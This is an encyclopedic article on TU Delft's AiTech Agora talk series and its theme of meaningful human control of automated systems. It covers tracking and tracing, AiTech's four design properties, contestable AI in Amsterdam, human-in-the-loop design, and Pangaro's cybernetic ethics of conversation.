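# The AiTech Agora talk series at TU Delft

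## What was the AiTech Agora, and what idea was it built around?

The AiTech Agora was a series of talks and discussions at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. AiTech, the university's interdisciplinary research programme on human control of autonomous technology, ran the series and welcomed researchers and students. The talks with known dates run from November 2020 to June 2022, though AiTech was already inviting people to Agora meetings in 2019. The speakers included a doctoral candidate, a postdoc, a department head and a professor from Carnegie Mellon University in the United States. Their subjects ranged from how data scientists reflect on their own work to the history of cybernetics. Cybernetics, which began in the 1940s, is the study of how animals, machines and groups use feedback to steer towards goals.

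AiTech's central idea was meaningful human control, the requirement that people can influence an automated system in a way that makes it right to hold them responsible for what it does.

### The problem

AiTech explained its purpose with two everyday cases in TU Delft's *What is meaningful human control?* In the first, a hiring algorithm mischaracterises an applicant, who loses a job as a result and wants someone to give the application the dignified consideration each job seeker deserves. In the second, Uber fares rise sharply because people are fleeing a terrorist attack, and a person on the street wants someone to make it possible to leave without spending $100. Both people lack someone who can change the outcome and answer for it. Either problem can occur without a malfunction. The pricing software may be doing exactly what its designers built it to do, which is part of why it is hard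 to say who is to blame.

This problem, in which an automated system causes harm and no person can properly bear the responsibility, is called a responsibility gap. Some definitions are stronger than others. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, defines a gap as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, describe situations where it is inherently difficult to attribute responsibility to human agents, which allows for cases where somebody is responsible but we cannot establish who. They also list the questions that follow a harmful event, such as whether the organisation using the system should have prevented the error, whether the developers should have designed it differently, whether the end user should have stepped in, and whether the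 legislature should have banned the system. Each of these parties can shift the blame to another.

Abbink and colleagues give several reasons why AI makes this worse. One is that people may have too little time to react, as when a partly automated car hands control back to its driver. Another is that even the designers of a deep neural network often cannot say how it arrived at an output. A third is that many parties with different interests build, regulate and use these systems, which mixes technical questions about control with legal and ethical ones.

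The phrase "meaningful human control" predates AiTech and comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. From 2013 the British organisation Article 36 circulated papers arguing that international law should require meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude control in name only. A soldier who presses a fire button whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, takes part in the attack without controlling it. According to Abbink and colleagues, many states accepted the phrase more readily than a ban on such weapons, partly because it allowed some autonomy and partly because it did not require them to define "autonomy".

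The worry about nominal control also applies to civilian systems. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper, makes the general point that putting a person "in the loop" guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities. For example, a recruiter who signs off hundreds of algorithmic rejections an hour is in the loop but may have little control over the decisions.

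Abbink and colleagues concede that giving a machine more independence can make it safer. Their example is a self-driving car, which cannot be drunk. AiTech therefore had to work out which kinds of control matter, rather than maximise human intervention, and it needed a definition to do so.

### Tracking and tracing

The definition came from the Delft philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they complained that policy-makers and technical designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and set out to lay the foundations of one. They started from "guidance control", a concept the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the debate on free will. Roughly, a person has guidance control over an action when it comes from a process that is the person's own and that responds to reasons, so that a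 good enough reason to act otherwise would have made a difference. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this to machines and the people around them, and arrived at two conditions.

*Tracking* is the condition that a system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study of physicians, quotes the 2018 paper as saying that decision-making systems "should track (relevant) human moral reasons". This differs from how engineers usually think about control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classic control theory, which looks at the quality and quantity of the causal link between controller and machine, such as a hand on a steering wheel. Tracking instead concerns how far the machine's behaviour changes as its controllers'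 reasons and intentions change. On this view, physical contact with a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. Tracking also comes in degrees, so a designer can improve it.

*Tracing* is the condition that a system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven place this person "along the chain of design and operation", so the person need not be the user. Formally assigning someone responsibility is not enough, because the condition requires a proper moral understanding on that person's part.

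In the Uber case, a formula raises fares with demand. It responds well to one reason for raising them, which is that higher fares draw in more drivers when many people want a ride and few drivers are near. On an ordinary Saturday night, that may be the only reason that matters much. During an attack, people's need to get out of danger outweighs it, and the system fails tracking because a formula with demand as its only input cannot respond to that need. To pass, it would need some way for the emergency to change the fare, such as an automatic cap or a member of staff with the authority and time to suspend the increase.

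Tracing requires that at least one person behind the formula understands that it will raise fares whenever demand for cars surges, including when people are fleeing danger, and recognizes that they are answerable for this. Suppose the engineers knew how the formula behaved but thought emergencies were the operations team's responsibility, while the operations team assumed the software handled them. Then nobody meets the condition, and there is a responsibility gap.

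A system can meet one condition and fail the other. If a manager foresaw all this and left the formula alone, the system still fails tracking, but passengers know whom to blame. A pricing model trained on past data might hold fares down during the attack by luck, for reasons no one at the company could explain. Passengers would get the right fare, but no one could answer for later fares.

The example also shows a weakness. The 2018 wording refers to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, while *Realising Meaningful Human Control* refers to the reasons of the system's designated controllers, and these can differ. If the controller is a company that cares only about revenue, a $100 fare tracks its reasons perfectly. Somebody has to decide whose reasons count, and, as *Many roads lead to Rome* points out, that amounts to deciding which principles, norms and values the system should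 follow. Tracking and tracing do not settle that question, but they make it hard for a design team to avoid.

### From the 2018 launch to the first invitation

AiTech grew out of a research programme on the digital society started by the Association of Universities in the Netherlands. Karel Luyben, then TU Delft's rector, asked the computer scientist Inald Lagendijk and Jeroen van den Hoven, co-author of the 2018 paper, whether and how Delft could contribute. TU Delft's *Human control of artificial intelligence* recounts that when the two professors walked around the campus, they found AI already in use in decision-support software, robots, drones and nearly self-driving cars. The researchers they met were enthusiastic, but under closer questioning most were not sure how their systems worked inside or what errors in the input would lead to. Lagendijk complained that institutions were writing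 codes of behaviour while paying little attention to how engineers could meet them.

TU Delft launched AiTech in 2018, according to AlgoSoc's *Symposium and Opening Centre for Meaningful Human Control* (2024). The university's executive board and the faculties involved each provided half of the €2 million budget, which was to pay for eight postdocs over two years. The postdocs would come from four faculties: electrical engineering, mathematics and computer science; technology, policy and management; industrial design engineering; and mechanical engineering. Each would split their time between two faculties and a shared AiTech centre.

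Applicants had to propose a project that would raise awareness of human control, state criteria for what such control involved in their case, and end in a technical application. They also had to be able to quantify the control they described, which was hard because responsiveness to moral reasons has no obvious unit. Lagendijk said he would be "delighted" if, after two years, the team had four or five examples in which it had defined meaningful human control more clearly and built it into working systems.

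The founders wanted outsiders involved from the start. Lagendijk and Luuk Mur, the programme's secretary, stressed that anyone connected with the field could take part. According to TU Delft's article, this openness would "probably take shape in lectures and other gatherings". The article does not mention the name Agora, but the plan fits the talk series.

The first such gathering was a one-day symposium on Thursday 26 September 2019. Two of the speakers, the design researchers Elisa Giaccardi and Maria Luce Lupetti, helped organise it. According to TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, the programme opened with van den Hoven and Filippo Santoni de Sio on the ethics of AI from the standpoint of meaningful human control. Evgeni Aizenberg followed on designing for human rights, and Luciano Cavalcante Siebert on uncertainty as a driving force for meaningful human control.

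The talks after lunch were about design. Giaccardi's talk, "Out of control", dealt with what happens to control when autonomous systems meet the unpredictability of daily life, according to Delft Design for Values' *Videos 1st AiTech Symposium on Meaningful Human Control Now Online*. Gerhard Fischer gave a keynote on the trade-offs between AI and human-centred design, and Lupetti spoke about the stories people tell about autonomous systems and how to probe those stories with designed objects. The late-afternoon talks were mostly about engineering. David Abbink spoke on engineering systems under meaningful human control, Erwin Boer gave a second keynote on when a self-driving vehicle should rely on the human in safety-critical circumstances, Niek Beckers talked about measuring users' trust, and Arkady Zgonnikov talked about the predictability of interactions between people and AI.

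Aizenberg, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, Beckers and Zgonnikov later shared first authorship of *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021), the paper that set out AiTech's four design properties. The symposium was an early public appearance by the group that did much of the programme's work.

The audience took part in two interactive sessions, one before lunch and one near the end of the day. TU Delft's *1st AiTech Symposium*, an account of the day published on 31 October 2019, describes speakers and participants speculating together about what makes AI systems controversial. They also analysed examples of AI failures to work out what they meant by meaningful human control and how they should intervene. The account ends by saying that AiTech wanted to "build a community" and inviting interested researchers and students to join "the weekly AiTech Agora meetings",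 where they could exchange knowledge and ideas and look for ways to collaborate. It is unclear from the wording whether these meetings had already begun, so the date of the first Agora is uncertain.

### Format and recordings

The talks were weekly at first, but by 2022 AiTech was sending out invitations every two weeks, which matches the gap between the talks of 25 May and 8 June 2022. All four talks whose exact dates are known fell on a Wednesday.

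The format also changed during 2022. According to TU Delft's *AiTech Agora* (2022) notice for Kars Alfrink's talk on 2 March, the talk would last an hour, from 13:00 to 14:00, and the seminars would be online "for the foreseeable future". The *AiTech Agora* (2022) notice for Alessandro Bozzon's talk on 25 May scheduled 90 minutes, from 12:30 to 14:00, and invited people to attend on campus or online. The *AiTech Agora* (2022) notice for Kostas Tsiakas's talk on 8 June had the same arrangement. People asked for a place by email or signed up to a mailing list.

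The sessions could include discussion as well as a lecture. Bozzon, a professor of human-centred AI who called himself a novice in meaningful human control, planned to use his slot to draw the audience into discussion. In *Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro describes his 2020 session as both a public lecture and a conversation with "Deborah Foster", very probably Deborah Forster, one of the four-properties paper's AiTech authors.

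Recordings of the symposium talks went onto Collegerama, TU Delft's platform for recorded lectures. AiTech also had a YouTube channel, "AiTech - TU Delft". Hugging Face's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, a collection of texts and transcripts on AI safety, includes the channel among its video sources. That entry doesn't name individual videos, so it doesn't show which Agora talks AiTech filmed. Pangaro's site links to a video of his session.

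### The documented talks

Five Agora talks appear in public sources with a speaker and a title. TU Delft's event notices cover the three from 2022. The other two are known from *Presentation at AITech Agora (TU Delft)* (Sosa Hidalgo, 2020), an entry in Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's activity records, and *Cybernetics AI and Ethical Conversations* (Pangaro, 2020), a December 2020 post on Pangaro's website.

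| Date | Speaker | Title | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2020 | Mario Alberto Sosa Hidalgo | Of data scientists and AI: from critique to reflective practice | None mentioned |
| 2020 (posted in December) | Paul Pangaro | Cybernetics, AI, and Ethical Conversations | Yes, video linked from Pangaro's site |
| 2 March 2022 | Kars Alfrink | Contestable AI | None mentioned |
| 25 May 2022 | Alessandro Bozzon | Designing and Engineering for Meaningful Human Control | None mentioned |
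| 8 June 2022 | Kostas Tsiakas | Designing Human-AI interactions using Explainable and Human-in-the-Loop AI | None mentioned |

"None mentioned" means only that the announcement or activity record is silent about a recording. AiTech may still have made one.

The list is certainly far from complete. It has no talks from 2019, when AiTech described the meetings as weekly, or from 2021. Even in the best-covered period, from 2 March to 8 June 2022, the table lists only three meetings, while a fortnightly schedule would have allowed eight. Between October 2019 and July 2022, TU Delft used AiTech's news page for papers, an award, the symposium and a student's graduation project, but never for an individual Agora talk. The series may also have continued after 8 June 2022, since AiTech was still offering invitations to future meetings in its notice for that day.

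## How did speakers propose to keep people in control of AI systems?

Three talks from 2022 covered how to design AI systems that people can control. Alessandro Bozzon discussed AiTech's design requirements, which concern everyone from a system's engineers to its users. Kars Alfrink wanted people subject to an automated decision to be able to dispute it. Kostas Tsiakas looked at how much influence users have over a system while it learns and makes decisions.

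### Bozzon and the four properties

Bozzon spoke on 25 May 2022 as a new member of the AiTech team. He had worked on AI, human-computer interaction and data science for more than a decade, and wondered how that work related to meaningful human control. In *Designing and Engineering for Meaningful Human Control*, Bozzon (2022) planned to compare some of his recent research with AiTech's paper on the four properties, which he cited by its preprint title, "Meaningful Human Control over AI Systems: Beyond Talking the Talk". He did not name the research in this abstract, so readers can learn more from it about his question than about his answer.

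The details of the proposal are in AiTech's paper on meaningful human control. AiTech announced the journal version on 18 May, a week before the talk, in TU Delft's *AiTech paper on Meaningful Human Control published in AI and Ethics* (2022). Bozzon was not one of the paper's thirteen authors.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues thought that tracking and tracing left engineers with too much to work out. A designer who accepts that a system should respond to the relevant person's moral reasons still has to find out who that person is and how software could recognise a moral reason. The authors came from engineering, computer science, philosophy, ethnography and design. They brainstormed ways to meet the two conditions, grouped the ideas by theme and arrived at four properties:

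1. The human-AI system has an explicit moral operational design domain, and the AI agent keeps to the boundaries of that domain.
2. The humans and AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context.
3. The relevant humans and AI agents have both the ability and the authority to control the system, which allows the humans to act on their responsibility.
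4. Explicit links connect the AI agents' actions to the actions of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The phrase "operational design domain" comes from the car industry, where it means the conditions in which an automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain kinds of road. Outside those conditions, the human driver is responsible. AiTech's *moral* domain covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. For instance, a hammer can be used as a weapon, but it ought to be used for nails.

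One of the paper's two running examples is a car that can normally complete a whole trip by itself. The driver must supervise it constantly and take over when prompted. But the driver may let go of the wheel, and the car does not check whether they are paying attention. The manufacturer's advertising emphasises how much the car can do alone.

To give this car the first property, its designers have to write down where it may drive and which moral reasons it should respect. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. These can conflict, since a car that slows down for every hazard is safer but takes longer. Some boundaries are easy to enforce, for example with geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. Moral boundaries are harder because people disagree about them and they are hard to quantify. The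 researchers therefore want people, rather than the car, to decide when to depart from these boundaries, and they include the option of not using AI at all.

The second property concerns how the driver and the car represent each other. If the driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody is driving. Advertising that oversells the automation makes this mistake more likely. The car also needs to represent people outside it, and its designers have to decide whether it should track only a pedestrian's position and path or also estimate their age and intentions.

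For the third property, the authors borrow a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems:

responsibility ≤ control authority ≤ ability

Under this rule, people should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. The driver in the example has the authority, since they can brake, steer or take over at any time, but their ability is more doubtful. The car might warn them too late, or they might have lost driving skill through long periods of just watching. Blaming the driver would then break the rule. A manufacturer could make the car fall back to a safe state, or have the driver and the car steer together continuously so that the driver stays involved.

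People can have very little time to take back control from an automated system. TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* describes how Jeremy Banner was driving a Tesla in Florida on 1 March 2019 when a truck with a semi-trailer turned onto the road ahead. Banner had switched on the autopilot ten seconds earlier, and the car went under the trailer at full speed. He had the authority to brake, but whether he was able to depends partly on how quickly someone who has just handed over the driving can notice that the car is not reacting.

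The fourth property requires links between people's decisions and what the car does. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the car should know that they are responsible for it, even if the car carries it out much later. Investigators should also be able to trace a crash back to the decisions that led to it. If engineers chose how late a takeover warning could come, for example, the company should have a record of who made that choice and why. This is difficult when many people and interacting components contribute to one outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge they may be demanding more than the original tracing condition did, but they think nobody could inspect tracing without such links.

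According to the paper, a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but one that has all four may still fall short. Each property also comes in degrees, and the paper sets no threshold for any of them. For example, a car company could document its moral domain, train its drivers and log its decisions, and still not know whether its takeover warning comes early enough. This is the most serious weakness of the proposal as a design tool, because a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to conclude that it has done enough. The two example systems are hypothetical, so they illustrate the properties without testing whether designing with them improves control.

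The authors concede a further limit, which is that people can knowingly build an unethical system and keep it under perfectly good control.

### Alfrink and the right to dispute a decision

Alfrink, then a doctoral candidate, spoke on 2 March 2022. TU Delft advertised the talk as "Contestable AI", but its title in *Presentations*, Alfrink's own list of talks, is "Meaningful Human Control Through Contestability by Design". The second title connects the talk more clearly to AiTech's theme: people affected by a system gain some control over it when they can dispute what it does.

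Alfrink (2022) announced in *Contestable AI* that the talk would report on a study that extracted a design framework from the research literature. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) published that study as *Contestable AI by Design*. They submitted it in August 2021, and the journal accepted it in August 2022. The talk fell between those dates, so the version Alfrink presented may have differed in places from the published one.

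In TU Delft's *Designing the sparks for a conversation*, Alfrink argues that people need a way to appeal decisions, because an explanation is not much use to someone who can't act on it. If a bank rejects a loan application, for example, explaining the decision makes it clearer but leaves the applicant without a loan. Alfrink and colleagues add that an appeal needs a real exchange of arguments between the person affected and someone who can change the decision. Having a human in the loop isn't enough if they never hear from the person affected.

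To build the framework, the researchers searched the database Scopus for papers from 2016 to 2021 that mentioned AI, design and a word for contesting or disputing. They discarded irrelevant results, such as papers that used "contest" to mean a competition, then followed citations backwards and forwards to find more. They ended up with 19 sources. From these they picked out passages describing something a designer could do, grouped similar passages and labelled each group. This produced five features of a system and six practices for developing one.

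| Feature | What it does | Main users | Sources behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | Limit what the system can do unilaterally, e.g. by running its decisions past a second system | Developers, who build them in | 2 |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | Lets people correct or override a decision, or add missing context | Human controllers, sometimes the people affected | 5 |
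| Explanations of system behaviour | Give the reasons for a decision and a justification for it | People affected | 13 |
| Human review and intervention requests | Let people question a decision and have someone reconsider it | People affected and third parties acting for them | 14 |
| Tools for scrutiny | Provide documents and performance data about the whole system | People affected and third parties | 9 |

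Many papers in this literature support explanations and human review, but only two support built-in safeguards.

The six practices follow the stages of a system's life. *Ex-ante safeguards* come first, when an organisation assesses possible harms and decides what people will be able to contest. *Agonistic approaches* to machine-learning development involve affected people in arguments about data and models, on the assumption that conflict is legitimate and can improve the system. *Quality assurance during development* includes testing with those people before release, and *quality assurance after deployment* means monitoring results and using complaints to correct the system. *Risk mitigation* includes teaching users what the system can and can't do. *Third-party oversight* gives bodies such as regulators and civil society groups a role throughout.

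*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) shows how this could work for a citizen. It describes the cars Amsterdam uses to enforce paid parking. Software reads the number plates of parked vehicles and checks them against a national register. If nobody pays within five minutes of the scan, an inspector looks at four photos to see whether the software misread the plate or whether there was a good reason for the car to be there, such as unloading. If in doubt, the inspector sends a colleague on a scooter. The owner of a fined car has six weeks to appeal through a website, which shows the photos with bystanders blurred.

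Suppose a driver is fined because the inspector didn't notice that they had stopped to unload a washing machine. The website already lets the driver see the evidence and object. Under the framework, the city would also have to explain why it considers the fine justified, and an official with the power to cancel it would have to engage with the driver's argument. If many drivers complained about the same street, the city would use their complaints to change the system, perhaps by requiring a scooter visit wherever the photos tend to be unclear. A consumer group could raise the recurring problem on the drivers' behalf.

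Some disputes are about whether scan cars should be used for a task at all. In *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, Alfrink (2023) recalls that the Rotterdam police used them during the pandemic to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart, and were reprimanded in December 2022 for breaking privacy law. Appealing a parking fine could not have settled that dispute, so the framework needs development practices as well as an appeals process.

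After the talk, Alfrink and three colleagues presented the idea to 17 civil servants who worked with AI in Amsterdam, using a two-minute video about a fictional camera car that finds rubbish. In the video, the car makes people feel watched, mistakes other objects for rubbish and becomes less accurate as the city changes. Residents get an explanation, contact the city, discuss the problem with a representative and settle on a response. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images and updates the model regularly.

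In interviews held from May to September 2022, the strongest objection to contestability was that it favours people who are good at complaining. Some civil servants called this "reporting inequality". Affluent neighbourhoods report stray rubbish more often and get better service as a result, and the real Amsterdam pilot that inspired the video was partly an attempt to correct this. If the city adjusted the cars' software in response to complaints, it could bring the same inequality back. Some interviewees replied that a change prompted by one complaint can still be worth making if it helps most residents. Many thought that officials would have to weigh the complaints, which gives much of the control back to the city.

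Another obstacle is that people may misunderstand how well a system works. One civil servant described colleagues treating an "intersection over union" score of 0.8 as 80% accuracy, when the score measures how well the area the software marks overlaps with the actual object. If the city's own staff make this mistake, residents are unlikely to catch it. The city also had no way to use residents' corrections to retrain its machine-learning models. Alfrink and colleagues interviewed only officials, so their study is evidence of what officials expect to go wrong, and residents might name other problems.

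The framework was untested when it appeared, as its authors say. *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, reports on five workshops with 18 practitioners, which yielded ten concept designs. The workshops provide some evidence that designers can use the ideas, but no evidence that citizens get better decisions as a result. Alfrink's doctoral thesis, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, extended the work to electric-vehicle charging and fraud risk models, also in Amsterdam.

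Pangaro had made a related proposal to the Agora in 2020, arguing that deliberate design could enable ethical conversations between people and machines as well as among people. According to the literature behind Alfrink's framework, however, software can explain how it reached a decision, but only a person can properly argue about why the decision is right, so a city could not hand its appeals over to a chatbot.

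### Tsiakas and the person in the loop

Tsiakas, a postdoc in human-centred design, spoke on 8 June 2022. In *Designing Human-AI interactions using Explainable and Human-in-the-Loop AI*, Tsiakas (2022) set out to compare how much autonomy the algorithm and different kinds of users had in three prototypes: socially assistive robots, computer vision for cognitive assessment, and personalised game-based learning.

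All three fit his earlier career. Tsiakas wrote his doctoral thesis at the University of Texas at Arlington on personalising assistive robots and cognitive training. He then used computer vision at Yale to assess children's executive functioning (skills such as planning and self-control) from their body movements. In Eindhoven, he worked on explainable AI to help students manage their own learning.

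The abstract has no study designs or results, and does not specify who decided what in each prototype. The answers might differ because the tasks do. A robot that coaches someone through memory exercises has to choose the next exercise during the session, so the user could object immediately, while a therapist could set limits beforehand. A child whose movements a camera is assessing has much less to decide, so it matters more whether a clinician can reject the score. A learning game could recommend a level and let the pupil choose another, and a teacher could review the pattern of choices later.

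Tsiakas proposed combining explainable AI, which gives people understandable reasons for what a system did, with a human-in-the-loop arrangement, which lets them take part in its learning or decisions while it runs. For example, if an educational game explains that it chose easy exercises because a pupil answered slowly, the teacher might know that the pupil was only tired and correct the choice. Without the explanation, the teacher could still intervene but would have to guess what to correct.

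A person's corrections can be wrong. If a teacher underestimates a pupil and the game learns from the teacher's corrections, it will keep giving the pupil work that is too easy, and the teacher may take this as confirmation of the low estimate. Adding a person improves the system only if that person notices errors the algorithm misses.

### Who is in control, and do they notice errors?

The three proposals give control to different people at different times.

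| Proposal | Who holds control | When | Over what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four properties (discussed by Bozzon) | Designers, operators, users and managers, each within their ability | From design through operation | Where the system may operate and when people override it |
| Contestability (Alfrink) | People affected, and the officials who answer them | During development and after a decision | Individual decisions and the system's design |
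| Human-in-the-loop and explainable AI (Tsiakas) | Different kinds of users, sharing decisions with an algorithm | While the system learns and decides | How the system learns and what it decides |

Timing limits where each approach works. A city can refund a parking fine weeks later, but an appeal cannot help a driver who is about to hit a truck. Alfrink and colleagues say their framework probably does not cover shared control of autonomous vehicles, and refer readers to research on meaningful human control for that. The approaches can still be combined. For instance, before automated cars arrive, residents could contest where the cars may drive, and so help define the moral domain that AiTech's first property requires.

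All three also depend on somebody noticing that something is wrong. The EU's AI Act will likewise require providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Organisations using these systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A workshop in Eindhoven in July 2025 gave reasons to doubt that this will be enough. According to AlgoSoc's *Designing a 'fair' human-in-the-loop* (2025), Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam and Jacqueline Kernahan of TU Delft asked participants to play the developers, the overseers or the people affected in two real cases, one from healthcare and one from welfare. After learning what had actually happened, the participants concluded that both systems had reinforced the overseers' biases, because the developers had built the systems on the overseers' own intuitions.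 An overseer who shares a system's bias sees nothing odd in a biased result. Participants also thought that everyone involved had trusted the systems too much because they seemed objective.

The workshop collected impressions from people playing roles. These can suggest why oversight fails, but they can't show how often, because the workshop did not measure how many errors real overseers catch.

Every group felt powerless to change the system, including the participants playing its developers. Each group also tended to assume that the others had more information and control, although all of them had received the same handouts. If an organisation asks each party whether somebody else could step in, they may therefore all say yes when nobody can. To apply AiTech's third property correctly, the organisation would have to check what each person can actually see, change and stop.

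## What did speakers question about AI and the way it is made?

Two talks from late 2020 focused more on the field of AI than on controlling particular systems. Paul Pangaro, then a professor of practice in human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon, argued that AI had lost sight of human purposes and that cybernetics could help recover them. Mario Sosa Hidalgo, of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, looked at how data scientists think about their work.

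### Pangaro's case for cybernetics

Pangaro began with the Macy Meetings, a series of small conferences that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation of New York funded between 1946 and 1953. People from many disciplines came to work out how living and technological systems pursue goals. In *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (1991), the Austrian physicist Heinz von Foerster recalled joining a 1949 meeting attended by about 20 people, including the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. His English was so poor that the group made him editor of the proceedings to force him to learn. He could barely pronounce the conference's title, "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems", so he proposed calling it "Cybernetics", after the book Wiener had published the year before.

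Von Foerster explained the circular mechanism with the example of a girl turning on a light. Nobody can predict the exact path of her hand, but it will predictably reach the switch because she keeps correcting its movement by eye.

According to Pangaro, AI grew out of this work. Warren McCulloch, who chaired the meetings, had published a mathematical model of the neuron with Walter Pitts in 1943, and Pangaro dated neural networks from that model. In his timeline, the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI set the new field against cybernetics, programs built on explicit symbols took over, and the 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended work on neural networks for a while. Neural networks returned in the 1980s and later benefited from the internet's data and much greater computing power. Cybernetics languished until about 2010. This history is good evidence that the two fields share origins, but it doesn't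 show that cybernetics can repair what AI has done.

In the slides for *Cybernetics AI and Ethical Conversations*, Pangaro attributed mostly familiar harms to "today's AI": the manipulation of attention and elections, loss of privacy, deepfakes, interfaces that trick their users, biased law-enforcement algorithms, facial recognition as a means of social control, and the overpowering of human abilities. Some of these have causes besides AI. Police use of facial recognition, for example, also depends on police who want it and laws that allow it. Pangaro and his collaborators later narrowed their criticism. The American Society for Cybernetics' *NewMacyMeetings* defines "Today's AI" as the harmful algorithms at the core of the large internet platforms, and in *#NewMacy 2021* (2021), his overview of the project, Pangaro concedes that not all AI is negative.

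Pangaro called these harms "wicked problems", meaning problems that are hard to tame and need constant attention. He argued that people can tame them only by acting together, which requires agreement. To agree, they have to engage with one another, which takes a shared language. He therefore wanted new Macy Meetings that would cross disciplines, countries and generations, with cybernetics as the "glue". Mead had similarly said that the original movement's ideas let members of many disciplines talk "in a language which all could understand".

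The weakest step in this argument is the idea that people must settle their differences before they can act on a wicked problem. A parliament can restrict facial recognition by majority vote while the police and the manufacturers still object, and waiting for them to agree would give them a veto. Conversation may well produce a better law, though.

Pangaro also asked what the alternatives to cybernetics were, and answered, "None apparent." He argued that science, governance, engineering, psychology and several other approaches had failed, but his slides contain no examples. To show that governance has failed, he would have to name the laws or institutions that people tried and what they were meant to achieve. Even if every other field had failed, cybernetics might fail too, and after half a century of neglect it had few recent successes. The slides mention Stafford Beer's Cybersyn, a project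 to regulate a country's economy, but not how well it worked.

Elsewhere, Pangaro's project was more modest. The question for speakers at its first session, in September 2020, was "Why Can't Cybernetics Tame Pandemics?", according to *#NewMacy 2021*. Cybernetic Forests' *Urgent Questions* reports that Pangaro opened the second session, which was about AI, by saying that cybernetics had something to offer, a claim that is much easier to defend. In *Cybernetics Escapes the Laboratory*, he later called for increasing the capabilities of cybernetics by gathering methods from around the world, which suggests that he did not think the existing ones were enough.

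### Pask's model of conversation

Pangaro took his idea of conversation from Gordon Pask, the British cybernetician with whom he did his doctorate. Pask wanted to understand rigorously what makes conversation work, and to build machines that could converse as people do.

In the version of Pask's model that Pangaro showed, two participants meet in some context, each with a goal. They need a shared language to exchange messages. Each evaluates the replies and may learn from them, and if the two reach an agreement, they can act on it. For example, a patient may want to stop taking a blood-pressure drug while the doctor wants the blood pressure to stay down. The doctor first has to find out that "I can't take these" means the pills make the patient drowsy. The doctor then suggests taking them at bedtime, and the patient agrees to try it for two weeks and starts that evening. Both have kept their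 goals and learned something about the other's.

The underlying structure is two linked feedback loops. Each participant compares the situation with a goal and acts on the difference, and each action changes the situation for the other.

This kind of conversation doesn't need words. *Gordon Pask's Conversation Theory and Interaction of Actors Theory* (Tilak, Manning and colleagues, 2024), which Pangaro co-wrote, describes Musicolour, a machine Pask built that turned a musician's playing into a light show. When the playing became repetitive, the machine reduced its output, as if bored, which prompted the musician to try something else. Pask held that a system that really teaches must also be able to learn from its student. Tilak and colleagues contrast this with the now dominant practice of inferring what people want from their past digital behaviour. A video site adapts to someone by recommending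 more of what they watched last month, but they may have no way to explain that they were ill then and would now like something more demanding.

Pangaro defined an effective conversation as one in which something changes and brings lasting value to "one or more participants". A salesperson who talks someone into a useless insurance policy meets that definition. It is too loose for Pangaro's purposes, so he needed an ethical rule as well as a model.

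### Von Foerster's rule and the two axioms

The rule came from *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*, a speech von Foerster gave to a conference of family therapists in Paris. He argued that some questions, such as whether 3,396,714 is divisible by two, are already settled by the framework in which we ask them. We are free to decide only the questions that no framework settles. His central example was whether we are apart from the universe, watching it through a peephole, or part of it, so that whatever we do changes it.

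This freedom brings responsibility, which some people welcome and others find an "unbearable burden". Von Foerster thought people had built hierarchical institutions to escape it, in which nobody can locate responsibility because everyone was told what to do. This is close to the responsibility gap that AiTech worked on. He advised always trying to act in ways that increase the number of choices. He thought people can demand ethics only of themselves, in the form "I shall", while "thou shalt" belongs to moral codes.

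Pangaro turned this into two axioms for designers, also in the first person. The first is to always act to increase the total number of choices for a user. On his slide, he added, "What the hell does this mean? How do we do this?" The second is to create conditions in which others can converse, both with other people and with themselves. Conversing with oneself makes sense in Pask's theory because it separates a body or machine from the sets of ideas it carries, so one person can carry several and pit them against each other.

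He also said that designers should aim for three kinds of interface. A cooperative interface lets the participants' points of view develop towards understanding and agreement. An ethical interface is reliably open about what it does and why, and a humane one lets any participant influence where the conversation goes. The slide after the ethical interface showed only the words "Terms and Conditions" and "Privacy Policy", presumably as counterexamples.

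A weather app might show new users a long legal document and a button marked "I agree", so that they must accept everything or go without the forecast. A designer following the first axiom would add working alternatives, such as typing in a town instead of sharing a location, or paying a small fee to avoid advertising trackers. Under the second axiom, users could ask why the app wants their location at night and get an answer that names whoever receives the data. They could show the answer to a friend, think it over and change their minds a month later without losing their accounts. But if the company never changes its terms, however many users object, only the users are learning, and Pask would have had reason to doubt that this was a conversation.

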